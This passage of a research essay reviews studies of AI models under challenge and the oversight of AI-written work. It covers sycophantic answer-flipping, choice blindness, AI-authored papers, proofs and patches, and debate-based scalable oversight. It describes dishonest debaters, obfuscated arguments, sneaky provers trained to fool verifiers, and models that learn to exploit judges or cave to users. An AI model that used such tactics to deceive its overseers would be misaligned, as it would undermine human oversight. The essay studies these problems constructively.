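In a 2023 experiment called FlipFlop, ten models changed their answers about 46 percent of the time when a user asked whether they were sure. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 later models on facts, explanations and advice. It challenged each answer once, without evidence, with a remark such as "That's completely false". The models kept their original claim in 65 percent of replies, softened it in 18 percent, abandoned it in 15 percent and replaced it in under 2 percent. On the factual questions, about 96 percent of the original answers were correct.

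The models varied widely in how often they abandoned a claim, from 0.8 percent of replies for GPT-5.2 to 40 percent for DeepSeek 7B, a small open model. Newer models are not always firmer. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept its claims at least 24 percentage points less often than the average model, much like some small models from 2024. Even GPT-5.2 was less likely to keep a claim unchanged when the user said that its advice could cause real harm.

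A reader could easily mistake ChatGPT's cheerful agreement with Fairbanks for a change of mind. Alnasser and colleagues found that a third of all replies contained an apology, and that the model kept its claim in 59 percent of those. A reviewer has to ignore the tone and check whether the claim changed. On health advice, 57 percent of replies deferred to an outside authority, often by telling the user to see a doctor. That may be good advice for a patient, but a reviewer can't learn from it whether the model's claim was right.

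Small differences in a challenge have large effects on how often models give way, so it doesn't follow that models now give way a third as often as they did in 2023. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found that small open models adopted the user's answer 14 to 50 percentage points more often if the challenge named one. Moving an instruction about the format of the reply from the challenge to the question made one model give way more often and another less often. The evidence shows only that some recent models almost never abandon a claim after one unsupported challenge, unlike the models in FlipFlop.

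Training on feedback appears to cause much of the problem. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compared models before and after this training and concluded that it taught them to give in when a user disagrees. The trained models were less likely to abandon the correct answers they held most firmly, but they still abandoned between 6 and 52 percent of these when asked "Are you sure?"

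A model that never changed its answer would do perfectly on a test that counted only abandoned correct answers, and it would be useless to a reviewer who had found a mistake. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, therefore measured both effects of a challenge. If a is the share of answers that were right to begin with, c is the share of wrong answers the model corrects and k is the share of right answers it abandons, accuracy changes by

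(1 − a)c − ak.

The open model Qwen3-4B got 66 percent of a set of multiple-choice questions right. Lee then told it "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and allowed it up to 1,024 tokens to reply. It corrected 43.2 percent of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6 percent of its right ones, so its accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points. With only 96 tokens, it corrected 12 percent of its wrong answers, and its accuracy did not improve.

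The same behaviour would be harmful in a model that was usually right. If 96 percent of its answers were correct, as in the factual questions that Alnasser and colleagues used, the same rates would lower its accuracy by about 11 points. A better model would presumably abandon fewer right answers when challenged, but it would also have fewer wrong ones to correct.

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, found much less self-correction in short answers to factual questions. Asking repeatedly corrected two of 81 wrong answers that the open model Qwen2.5-7B had already repeated once. Telling the model the correct answer corrected at least three quarters of them. The models in Lee's experiment had more room to reason, which may explain part of the difference. Tran also found that suggesting a plausible wrong answer led models to abandon many correct ones. A model may therefore agree with a reviewer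 who asks "Shouldn't the dose be 20 milligrams?" whether or not that dose is correct. The reviewer would learn more by asking how the model arrived at the dose.

A model can also stick too closely to its first answer. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that a model was less likely to change its answer when it could see the one it had given earlier. This effect largely disappeared when researchers told the model that the earlier answer came from another model. So when a model seems to defend its answer on principle, it may sometimes just be staying consistent with what it said before.

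All of these experiments used separate questions or short pieces of advice. An author defending a long argument has to decide what else changes after conceding a point, and a multiple-choice test can't measure that.

### How well people explain themselves

People also give reasons that can't be the real ones. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason. They explained their choice by citing nonexistent differences between the pairs.

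Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of two faces and then secretly swapped the photographs. People noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time, and often gave detailed reasons for choosing the face they had actually rejected. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*. Lindsey's models did something much like it when they explained a word they hadn't chosen.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with AI text. Fifty people read pairs of chatbot replies and chose the better one, but on some trials the page swapped in the rejected reply before they explained their choice. They missed 91 percent of the swaps. One person chose a reply that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other reply, which said that Lucifer is a planet, the same person praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

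Wu also tested 15 models by calmly telling them that they had chosen the other reply. Nine of them accepted this at most 1.5 percent of the time, and the other six between 4 and 33 percent. The models look much better than the people, but their original choice and reasons were still in the conversation, while the people had to rely on memory. When Wu had the models choose without giving reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 52 percent, though six models still caught nearly every false claim.

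When explicitly pressed to change their minds, the models abandoned their preferences in a median of 91 percent of trials, even though they knew what they had chosen. Wu didn't put people under the same pressure, so the experiment can't show whether people would have held out longer. Many of the choices were also close, and it is more reasonable to give way on which of two mediocre replies is better than it is on a fact, such as where the tonsils are.

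Models and people therefore differ in degree, and the difference depends on how much the person has at stake. People rating strangers' text for a few minutes have little reason to remember it. In similar experiments on moral attitudes, participants noticed between a third and a half of the swaps. An author who has spent a year on a paper would presumably notice if someone reversed its conclusion.

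Choice blindness undermines the argument that nobody meant a text if the model that wrote it invents reasons for it afterwards. People invent reasons too, so the same argument would apply to a good deal of human writing. Reviewers don't rely on authors to observe their own minds. They check authors' answers against the protocol, the data and the rest of the paper, and they can check a model's answers the same way.

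### What a good defence would look like

Suppose a model has read a hospital's records and written a memo that makes twelve claims and recommends that the hospital stop using a drug. A single fluent answer won't show a reviewer whether the model can defend the memo.

The reviewer could first ask several separate copies of the conversation which three claims the recommendation depends on. If the copies picked at random from twelve claims, two of them would share an average of 3 × 3/12 = 0.75 claims. If they nearly always name the same three, the model isn't making up a new answer each time. But the three claims may be obvious to any careful reader, so the reviewer should also put the question to fresh sessions of the same model, and to a different model, giving them only the memo. If these agree just as well, the structure is clear from the memo itself, which is good for the reviewer but doesn't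 show that the memo's author has anything to add.

Next, the reviewer could raise both sound and unsound objections. A sound one might be that the patients who took the drug were on average ten years older than the others, so age could explain the deaths. An unsound one might be that the trial doesn't count because it took place in Norway. The reviewer should raise both kinds in the same tone, avoid naming a preferred conclusion, and let the model reason before it answers. If the model concedes 80 percent of the sound objections and 10 percent of the unsound ones, the difference of 70 points measures how well it tells them apart. A model that concedes everything or nothing scores zero.

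If the model really concedes a point, it should also revise the claims that the objection undermines. If it accepts that age could explain the deaths, it should weaken the recommendation and the paragraph warning doctors about the risk. Thanking the reviewer and adding a sentence about age would not be enough.

The best test of whether the model's stated reasons are real is for the reviewer to have it predict what it would have recommended if the death rates had been equal, or if the drug had cost half as much. For each change, someone then alters the records and has the model write ten new memos from them, without showing it the prediction. If the model gave the deaths as its deciding reason but still recommends stopping the drug when the rates are equal, that reason was invented, however well the model defended it. The shoppers would have failed this test, because they would have predicted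 that moving the stockings made no difference.

Fairbanks could have tried a small version of it by asking ChatGPT whether it would still have written "little" if she had asked for a solemn reply instead of a vicious one, and then requesting the solemn reply in a new conversation. If ChatGPT had correctly predicted that the hat would disappear, there would be some reason to believe that "little" was there to be funny.

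Someone else might predict the new memos just as well as the model that wrote the original. That doesn't matter to a reviewer who only wants to know what the recommendation depends on, because a correct prediction is useful whoever makes it. But the predictions would show that the model has an author's knowledge of its own argument only if they were better than those of another model given the same memo and records. None of the experiments described here made that comparison for a whole argument.

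## What reviewers report from research, mathematics and software

Researchers, mathematicians and programmers now have to decide whether to accept papers, proofs and code that models wrote. Some complain that the work is wrong, and others complain that they can't tell what some parts of it are for. Only the second complaint is about intention, though a hurried reviewer may not separate the two.

### Two rejected papers

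In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, then asked people who had written those papers to review the agents' work. These reviewers had spent months on the questions, so they knew them better than most reviewers would. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days and $3,000 of model use to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

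The agents did the engineering themselves, repairing crashing machines, running hundreds of experiments and writing code that reproduced every result. The reviewers liked the literature searches and thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, but they rejected both papers, with scores of 1 and 2 out of 6.

One agent had to design an alarm that would go off when new data made a model less accurate. The model was of a kind that makes predictions from tables of data, and the alarm had to exploit something special about how these models work. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "proof by example". The agent fell back on an alarm that used only the model's predictions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.76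 on artificial changes to the data and 0.60 on real ones.

These are plain errors or weaknesses, and Nguyen could find them because the paper's claims were clear enough to compare with its evidence. Another of his objections bears more directly on intention. One section described the alarm as using a published statistical test, while an appendix described a simple threshold. Nguyen couldn't tell which the agent had used, so he asked. A reviewer of the hospital memo with two deadlines would have the same problem, but in Nguyen's case the code would show which method the agent ran.

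The other agent had to find out whether adjusting a model's weights could control its personality, where each personality is a position in a space of traits. It studied five traits: formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. David Africa, the reviewer, thought the agent had picked them by hand, and noted that the results didn't extend to ten traits. The agent had also trained the model on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait mainly by counting typical words, which could make the training look more successful than it was.

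Africa also found the prose so "dense and heavily hedged" that it hid what the agent had done. The agents' logs help explain why. The agents had sent their drafts to AI reviewers, and they usually responded to a basic objection by narrowing a claim or adding a caveat. One AI reviewer complained of a 40-line block of arguments with hypothetical reviewers. Those lines had a purpose, but a reader with only the paper would struggle to see it, just as a doctor couldn't tell that the caveat about kidney patients was there for a grader. Human authors also add defensive sentences to satisfy referees, and readers find those puzzling too.

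Both papers had a thesis. The NeurIPS form asks reviewers for a summary that the authors would agree with, and both reviewers were able to write one. They had more trouble with individual parts of the papers. Nguyen complained that one section was full of engineering details that didn't help him understand the method, and that the paper read so "homogeneously" that he couldn't quickly separate the important points from the noise. Kirgis and colleagues had already asked the agents to rewrite both papers because the first versions were inscrutable.

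The aim of the personality paper also changed during the work. The agent had planned to show that traits carry over to behaviour it hadn't trained, but dropped this after an early test found nothing. Later, a comparison with a rival method overturned the paper's new main claim. Africa thought the results came from choices made after the fact. A reviewer who assumed the agent had designed each experiment to test the final thesis would therefore misunderstand some of them. People also change direction during research, but they usually reorganise the paper around their conclusion.

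Kirgis and colleagues repeated the first task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time. Two papers are also too few to show how often agents fail in these ways.

### A conference for AI authors

The papers at Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, came from many more research teams. Each paper had an AI system as its main author, usually with human co-authors. The organisers, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that three models scored 253 complete submissions. Human experts then reviewed the 79 highest-scoring submissions without seeing the models' reviews, and the organisers accepted 48.

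An economics professor thought the results of a paper on simulated job markets were "well supported". Gemini 2.5 Pro called another paper, on making generated text more like human writing, "technically flawless", but the paper's human reviewer suspected that the authors either hadn't finished the experiments or had reported only the good results. Unfinished experiments can be completed, but hiding bad results would give the reviewer reason to distrust the rest of the paper. The reviewer needed to know why results were missing and couldn't tell from the text.

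Most of the other faults that Bianchi and colleagues describe have little to do with intention. In more than half of the submissions, an automatic check flagged at least one reference as possibly invented. One paper named two different genes as its top marker of a disease. Human reviewers also considered some papers technically correct but uncreative.

For 23 percent of submissions and 15 percent of accepted papers, the human authors said that AI had done at least 95 percent of the work at every stage. People may have improved the papers by giving them a clearer point or just by catching mistakes, and we can't tell which from these figures. Experts read only the 79 papers that models rated highest, so their opinions are weak evidence about a typical submission.

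### Reading 722 mathematics papers

Readers of OpenAI's October 2026 mathematics release had almost the opposite problem. Many of the results were important and correct, but the papers were hard to read. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 of them. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote the next day, in *Open No More* (2026), that if the proofs held up, his field had made more progress in 24 hours than in the previous three decades. He also pointed out that the model had solved fewer than a tenth of the problems it was given.

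OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. None of the three came with code for the proof checker Lean, though Xena reports that about 45 percent of the 722 papers did.

Readers often repair a wrong sign in a human proof, because they can see what the author was trying to show and the correct sign gives that result. In this case the argument failed with the correct sign, so knowing what the model was trying to prove wouldn't have let a reader repair it.

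Readers can sometimes repair the statement of a theorem as well. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mathematician knows to exclude zero because the theorem's intended meaning is well known.

Checking that a statement is right is much harder when the statement is long. The company Axiom had its system prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones, and thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that the system had proved it. That is reasonable, because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false, though some mistakes would only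 have made it easier to prove.

A reader can also check a proof without understanding the idea behind it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours in 1985 on a handwritten manuscript by Johan Håstad, until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his adviser, Michael Sipser, stopped him and asked for the intuition, but Fortnow had none to offer. Håstad presumably had an idea, so failing to find the idea in a proof doesn't show that there isn't one.

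Fortnow told this story in response to complaints that OpenAI's papers were badly written. He thinks people forget how messy human proofs are, especially early versions. He gave up on fully understanding some famous ones even after hearing their authors give talks. When he gets stuck, he can now ask an AI. He sometimes asks the authors too, but usually as a last resort unless he can talk to them in person.

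One of OpenAI's papers proved the unique games conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately. Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version and got one. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) wondered why OpenAI hadn't done the same, since most, and perhaps all, of its papers were hard to read "even by experts". This fits the view that authors don't matter, because Claude could explain a proof it hadn't found, and readers didn't have to consult the model that wrote the original.

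People have also reworked a model's proof. In late October, OpenAI published a proof that the exponential-time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis is that no program can solve a standard type of logic problem much faster than by trying an exponentially growing number of possibilities. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes follow-up proofs by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, who aimed for simplicity instead of the fastest possible program. It recommends that readers who want to understand the result start with O'Donnell's.

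Simplifying a proof like this requires knowing which steps the main result needs and which only improve the numbers. A reader couldn't easily work that out from text that was only locally fluent. The follow-ups are therefore good evidence that mathematicians could recover the structure of an AI-written proof, although Anthropic's own proof, published by then, may also have helped. They are weaker evidence about AI writing in general, because a proof has a fixed conclusion that each step either contributes to or doesn't, while a policy memo may have no agreed purpose.

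Mathematicians want the ideas for practical reasons too. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that if the relevant mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 results, they could use them to do "all sorts of new things". A correct proof that nobody understands gives them only one theorem. A company can take responsibility for errors without giving mathematicians anyone to ask about the intuition behind a proof. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reported that when mathematicians criticised some earlier OpenAI results in August 2026, a spokesperson said the company took responsibility for the results' correctness.

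### A video with every paper

A referee who judged papers by their writing would have ranked the proof of the unique games conjecture near the bottom and been too lenient with a smoothly written paper whose human authors didn't understand it. The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is worried about papers of the second kind. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), it argues that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

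The committee allows authors to use AI, but every submission to the 2027 conference needs a video of an author explaining the work. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and nobody may submit more than five. The video is meant to ensure that somebody can do what Sipser asked of Fortnow. If a person can explain why a proof works, a referee can question them about it.

The rule doesn't guarantee this, because referees can't question a video and an author could read out a script that a model wrote. Referees could question every author live, but the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, so twenty-minute interviews alone would take 555 hours.

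An author could also meet the requirement honestly without having had the idea. Someone who spent a month studying a model's proof might explain it better than the model did. That person would understand the argument, could tell the referee which steps it needs and would probably notice if a correction broke it. For most of a referee's purposes, it doesn't matter that the author learned the proof by reading it.

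### Patches that pass the tests

Programmers thought about this problem long before language models. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that people who write a program build an understanding of it, which he called a theory, that code and documentation can't fully express. Someone who has the theory can explain how the program relates to the world and why each part is the way it is, and can see how to change it when needs change.

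One of Naur's examples is a group that wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. A second group set out to extend it. They had the code, thorough documentation and advice from the first group, but they still proposed several major changes as patches that would have ruined the design even if they had worked. The first group saw at once how to get the same result within the existing structure.

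The theory Naur describes gives a programmer much the same abilities that a reviewer hopes to find in an author, and one might expect models to write patches like the second group's. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, provides some evidence. It asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, to review 296 patches to three open-source projects, written by models from mid-2024 to late 2025. Nearly all the patches had passed automatic tests, and METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each one.

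METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that passed the tests, after adjusting for how strict these maintainers were. To measure their strictness, METR also showed them 47 human patches that the projects had accepted, and they approved only 68 percent. The adjustment divides a model's approval rate by this figure, so a model with 34 percent approval would score 50 percent.

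Maintainers rejected about a third of the changes that their own projects had once accepted. METR attributes this partly to subjective judgements about finishing touches, since the maintainers rated the average human patch as about 90 percent of the way to acceptable. Another reason may be that METR's maintainers were, in effect, reviewing each patch without its author or the conversation around it. In a discussion of coding tests, OpenAI notes that patches often result from long discussions between maintainers and contributors. Someone who sees only the final code may not know why the contributor wrote it that way.

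They rejected the models' patches for three main reasons: some didn't fix the problem, some broke other code, and some were badly written, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The first two are plain errors, and The Decoder emphasised that such errors accounted for many of the rejections. Patches like those from Naur's second group are most likely to be among the badly written ones. But these also include patches with ordinary bad style, so we can't tell from the study how many patches had no sensible design behind them.

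The complaints also changed as models improved. Claude 4 Opus had fewer patches that failed the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, and more that failed only on quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly on quality. Each model had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually explain or revise a patch. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults.

Some software projects have adopted rules for AI-written contributions. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned them in 2024 over concerns about copyright, quality and ethics. The copyright concern would apply even if every patch had a clear purpose. LLVM, a project that makes tools for building compilers, allows AI-written contributions but requires contributors to have read the code and expects them to be able to answer reviewers' questions about it. LLVM's rule is closer to the STOC video, because under it a person should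 understand the work, however it was produced.

Design documents are a harder case, because they are supposed to record the reasons that code leaves out. Suppose one says that an online shop will retry a failed payment three times. The document looks the same whether an engineer or a model wrote that number. If an engineer chose three because the bank blocks a card after the fourth attempt, a reviewer who raises it to five will get customers' cards blocked. If a model wrote "three" because such documents often do, nobody has yet decided how many retries there should be.

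The programmer behind the blog Lambda Land, mentioned at the start, distrusts model-written technical documents for this reason. His complaint would apply even if every sentence were true. It is one of the clearest reports of a missing intention, but it is one person's account, and he gives no count of how often his suspicion was right.

### Labels, workload and who complains

Nguyen and Africa knew that AI had written the papers they rejected, which could have affected their judgement. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), Zhu and colleagues found that readers couldn't tell AI text from human text without labels, but strongly preferred whichever text had the human label, even when the researchers had swapped the labels. Nguyen and Africa had also answered the same questions themselves. Africa remarked that the agent's paper missed the point of his own, which suggests that he thought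 it had a different aim rather than none.

However, a label can't create a contradiction between a section and its appendix. Kirgis and colleagues also compared the human reviews with those of an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper and the review form. It raised many of the same objections. For example, it called the five traits "the friendliest possible case" and pointed out that failing with six signals doesn't prove that every signal fails. This overlap supports the specific criticisms more than the low scores, because the AI reviewer didn't recommend accepting any draft and might have rejected good papers too.

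Vaguer complaints are more susceptible to bias from the AI label. Africa, for example, called the agent's choices "bizarre". Readers may look for the reason behind an odd choice if they believe a person made it, but may only note that it is odd if they believe a model did. Even without labels, reviewers disagree a good deal. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers and reached different decisions on about a quarter of them.

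Workload could have a similar effect. If an expert needed two days to read each of OpenAI's 722 papers, the whole set would take 1,444 days, or about six working years. Readers faced with that much text will give up on an awkward passage sooner and may then report that it has no point, when they might have found one if they had read it as patiently as a colleague's paper.

The people who write about their experiences are also not a random sample. An editor who can't make sense of a model's essay has more reason to write about it than a maintainer who accepts a model's patch without noticing anything unusual. METR reduced this problem by recruiting maintainers and paying them to review a fixed set of patches. Kirgis and colleagues chose their own two papers. They disclose that some of them doubt that AI will soon improve itself out of control, which could have influenced how they interpreted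 the agents' logs.

The better-controlled evidence is mostly about errors and quality. The maintainers in METR's study didn't know who had written the patches, but nobody asked them what each part of a patch was for. Reports that a text had no discernible purpose come mainly from people who knew or believed that a model had written it. Those people may be right, but they had less reason to keep looking for a purpose.

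## What scalable oversight needs from the author of an argument

The experts who read the agents' papers and OpenAI's proofs could have checked most of the work unaided, given enough time. Scalable oversight is for work that people can't reliably judge that way. Some proposed methods rely on the writer having an aim, while others would work even if the writer had none.

### Debate

In the best-known method, which *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out, two models argue in front of a human judge. Both models see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. Developers train each model to beat the other. The debates are mainly for training, so a user can later ask the trained model a question and take its answer without a debate.

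Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge now only has to decide whether Bob is right about the passport, without weighing up beaches, prices and the weather. If Alice had switched to Hawaii instead, she would have lost, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. Irving and colleagues admit that holding people to their first answer would be unnatural, because people learn from each other as they argue.

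A debate can be short because it follows a single path through all the possible points and counterpoints. Suppose Alice gives the wrong number of primes below a million. She then has to say how many are in each half of the range, and at least one of those counts must also be wrong. Bob says which one is wrong, Alice divides that half in two, and after about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge then only has to check whether that number is prime.

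The judge doesn't have to work out what either side is trying to show, because each side has to defend the answer it gave. If a debater's text were only locally fluent, its opponent could point out statements that didn't support the debater's answer. But each debater's overall aim is to win, which favours the truth only if, as Irving and colleagues put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They think experiments have to settle whether this is true.

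Recent results are mildly encouraging for human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known technology. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while hearing from a single advocate made no real difference. This is a clear gain, but random guessing between the two answers would have scored about 50 percent. Weaker models gained less consistently as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, though that drop could be chance.

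Carro and colleagues also instructed the debaters to keep to one coherent line of argument, because they thought models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position and differ only in wording. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model sticks to an assigned thesis without being told to.

### Cross-examination

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tried debate with people as both debaters and judges. They found that dishonest debaters often avoided refutation by making an ambiguous statement early on and later claiming to have meant whatever answered their opponent's objection.

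Suppose a debater defends a heart drug by saying that patients who took it were less likely to die. This is true of patients who finished the course, but only because those who died early never finished. The claim would be a good reason to use the drug if it held for everyone who started it, but it doesn't. The debater talks about patients who finished when the opponent questions the figures, then talks as if the figures covered everyone when the opponent asks why they favour the drug.

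Barnes and Christiano's solution is *cross-examination*. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of the debater as it was at that moment. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, and the copy has no record of which part of the argument the debate has moved on to. The opponent can then attack the step from the figures to the recommendation if the copy answers "patients who finished", or the figures if it answers "everyone who started". If the debater says something different from its copy, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction.

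Cross-examination is the closest of these methods to asking an author what they meant. But the debater needn't have had either meaning in mind when it wrote the sentence. The copy could choose one on the spot, and the judge would still have a definite claim to assess, provided the answer binds the debater from then on. An author who wants to keep a good reputation has a reason to stand by earlier answers. A model may reverse itself when a user merely sounds doubtful, so it needs a rule that makes it lose if it abandons an earlier answer.

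The rule could also punish an honest debater that hadn't settled on a meaning. Suppose a copy interprets each ambiguous phrase as the debater does 90 percent of the time. If the opponent asks about ten phrases, the two will agree on all of them only about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰). Training on such debates should therefore teach models to define their terms before anyone asks, which would help ordinary readers too.

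### Arguments too long to fault

Cross-examination didn't solve a problem that Barnes and Christiano call *obfuscated arguments*. A dishonest debater can build a long argument in which a few steps are false, without knowing which ones. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither can find the mistake. If one of 200 steps is false and the judge has time to check ten at random, the judge has a 5 percent chance of finding it.

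One of Barnes and Christiano's examples is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Mathematicians had shown that it was a product of smaller primes, but nobody had found them. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that it has any prime factors picks a number X and claims both that there is no factor below X and that there is none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but an honest debater can't reliably say which, because anyone who could would be able to find the factors. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, because it looks so unlike the honest argument. They found it much harder to tell honest and dishonest arguments apart in their physics debates.

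The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument. In the physics debates, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident about a small claim to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably too much to expect.

An obfuscated argument has a clear aim. A reviewer could explain why each of the 200 steps is there, and could probably predict which changes the author would accept. Knowing the aim helps a reviewer fix a sentence that doesn't express what its author meant, but it doesn't help with the false step in an obfuscated argument, because the author meant that step as written.

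Barnes and Christiano considered whether judges could spot such arguments by noticing that they aren't the debater's real reasons. They concluded that this wouldn't work, because an honest expert may also have to give reasons other than the ones that convinced them. A doctor who distrusts a drug after treating hundreds of patients can't show a lay judge that experience, so she has to build a case from published trials. If the judge finds a fault in one of the trials, the doctor may honestly refuse to change her mind. A reviewer who uses her written argument to predict what she would concede will be wrong, even though she argued sincerely.

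### Arguments with room for error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that a debater can defeat an obfuscated argument without finding the mistake. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then has to pick a subclaim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. If she can't find a probability that is clearly wrong, Bob wins.

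Suppose Alice's conclusion needs all 200 of her steps to be true, and Bob gives each step a probability of 99 percent. If mistakes in different steps are independent, the conclusion has a 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent, chance of being true. If Alice doesn't know which step is false, she can't reliably pick one where Bob is badly wrong, so Bob wins.

An honest Alice with 200 correct but delicate steps could lose in the same way. The method therefore works only for claims that have at least one *stable* argument, one that survives small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a programmer who supplies enough tests that the code probably works even if a reviewer doubts any single test. They prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can win, and that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without needing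 much more computing power. Their first definition of stability led to an error in the main theorem, which three of them found and fixed.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a simpler version in which an honest debater can win on each question, not just on average. Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or choose one of her subclaims to debate further.

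To see what counts as too sensitive, suppose Alice wants to justify a statistical method, and she and Bob agree that it is justified if most of the 99 papers on the subject support it. Alice claims that 66 do. If the method is not justified, at most 49 papers support it, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of finding a mistake. But if Alice claims that only 50 papers support the method, a single mistake would overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it.

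The judge avoids a lot of work when subclaims have subclaims of their own. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims, there are 99³ = 970,299 claims three levels down. If Bob has a one in four chance of choosing a false claim at each level, he has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false argument in each run. About 190 runs give him a 95 percent chance of catching it, and the judge has to decide only one small claim per run.

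These methods require Alice to list her subclaims and agree to a rule for how they combine, so the judge doesn't have to guess what she was trying to do. The list is much like an argument map that she draws herself. The calculation also suggests which arguments people can oversee. Bob knows which claim to check when a memo rests on a single essential one, but if it rests on twelve and fails if any one is false, he has only a one in twelve chance of guessing the false one.

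### Legible solutions and written critiques

Developers can also train models to write solutions that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small verifier to predict whether a solution was correct. They trained a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and a "sneaky" prover to write wrong ones that would fool it. The verifier became harder to fool during training. People with limited time became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions, but worse at checking the sneaky prover's. Clear writing helped these readers only when the prover had been trained to write correct solutions, and they couldn't tell from the clarity whether it had been.

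Similar training has since become more common. Li and colleagues mention large-scale mathematics training in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. Carro and colleagues describe two results from 2026 on training models through debate. In one, models cheated less than under ordinary training with AI feedback. In the other, the models became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

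A judge can use a written critique without a debate. One model answers a question, another critiques the answer, and the judge decides whether to accept it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this with weaker models as judges of code and logic puzzles. Adding a critic helped in three of the five pairs of models tested, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

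In the two pairs where the critic didn't help, it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges in those pairs also checked the answer much less once they had a critique to read. They summarised the critic's disagreement as testimony when they should have verified it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the experiment can't separate the two faults because they occurred together. But verifying a critique's claims is sensible advice for people too. A judge who has to check each point of a critique anyway doesn't need to know what the critic was trying to achieve.

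### Critics that missed faulty reasoning

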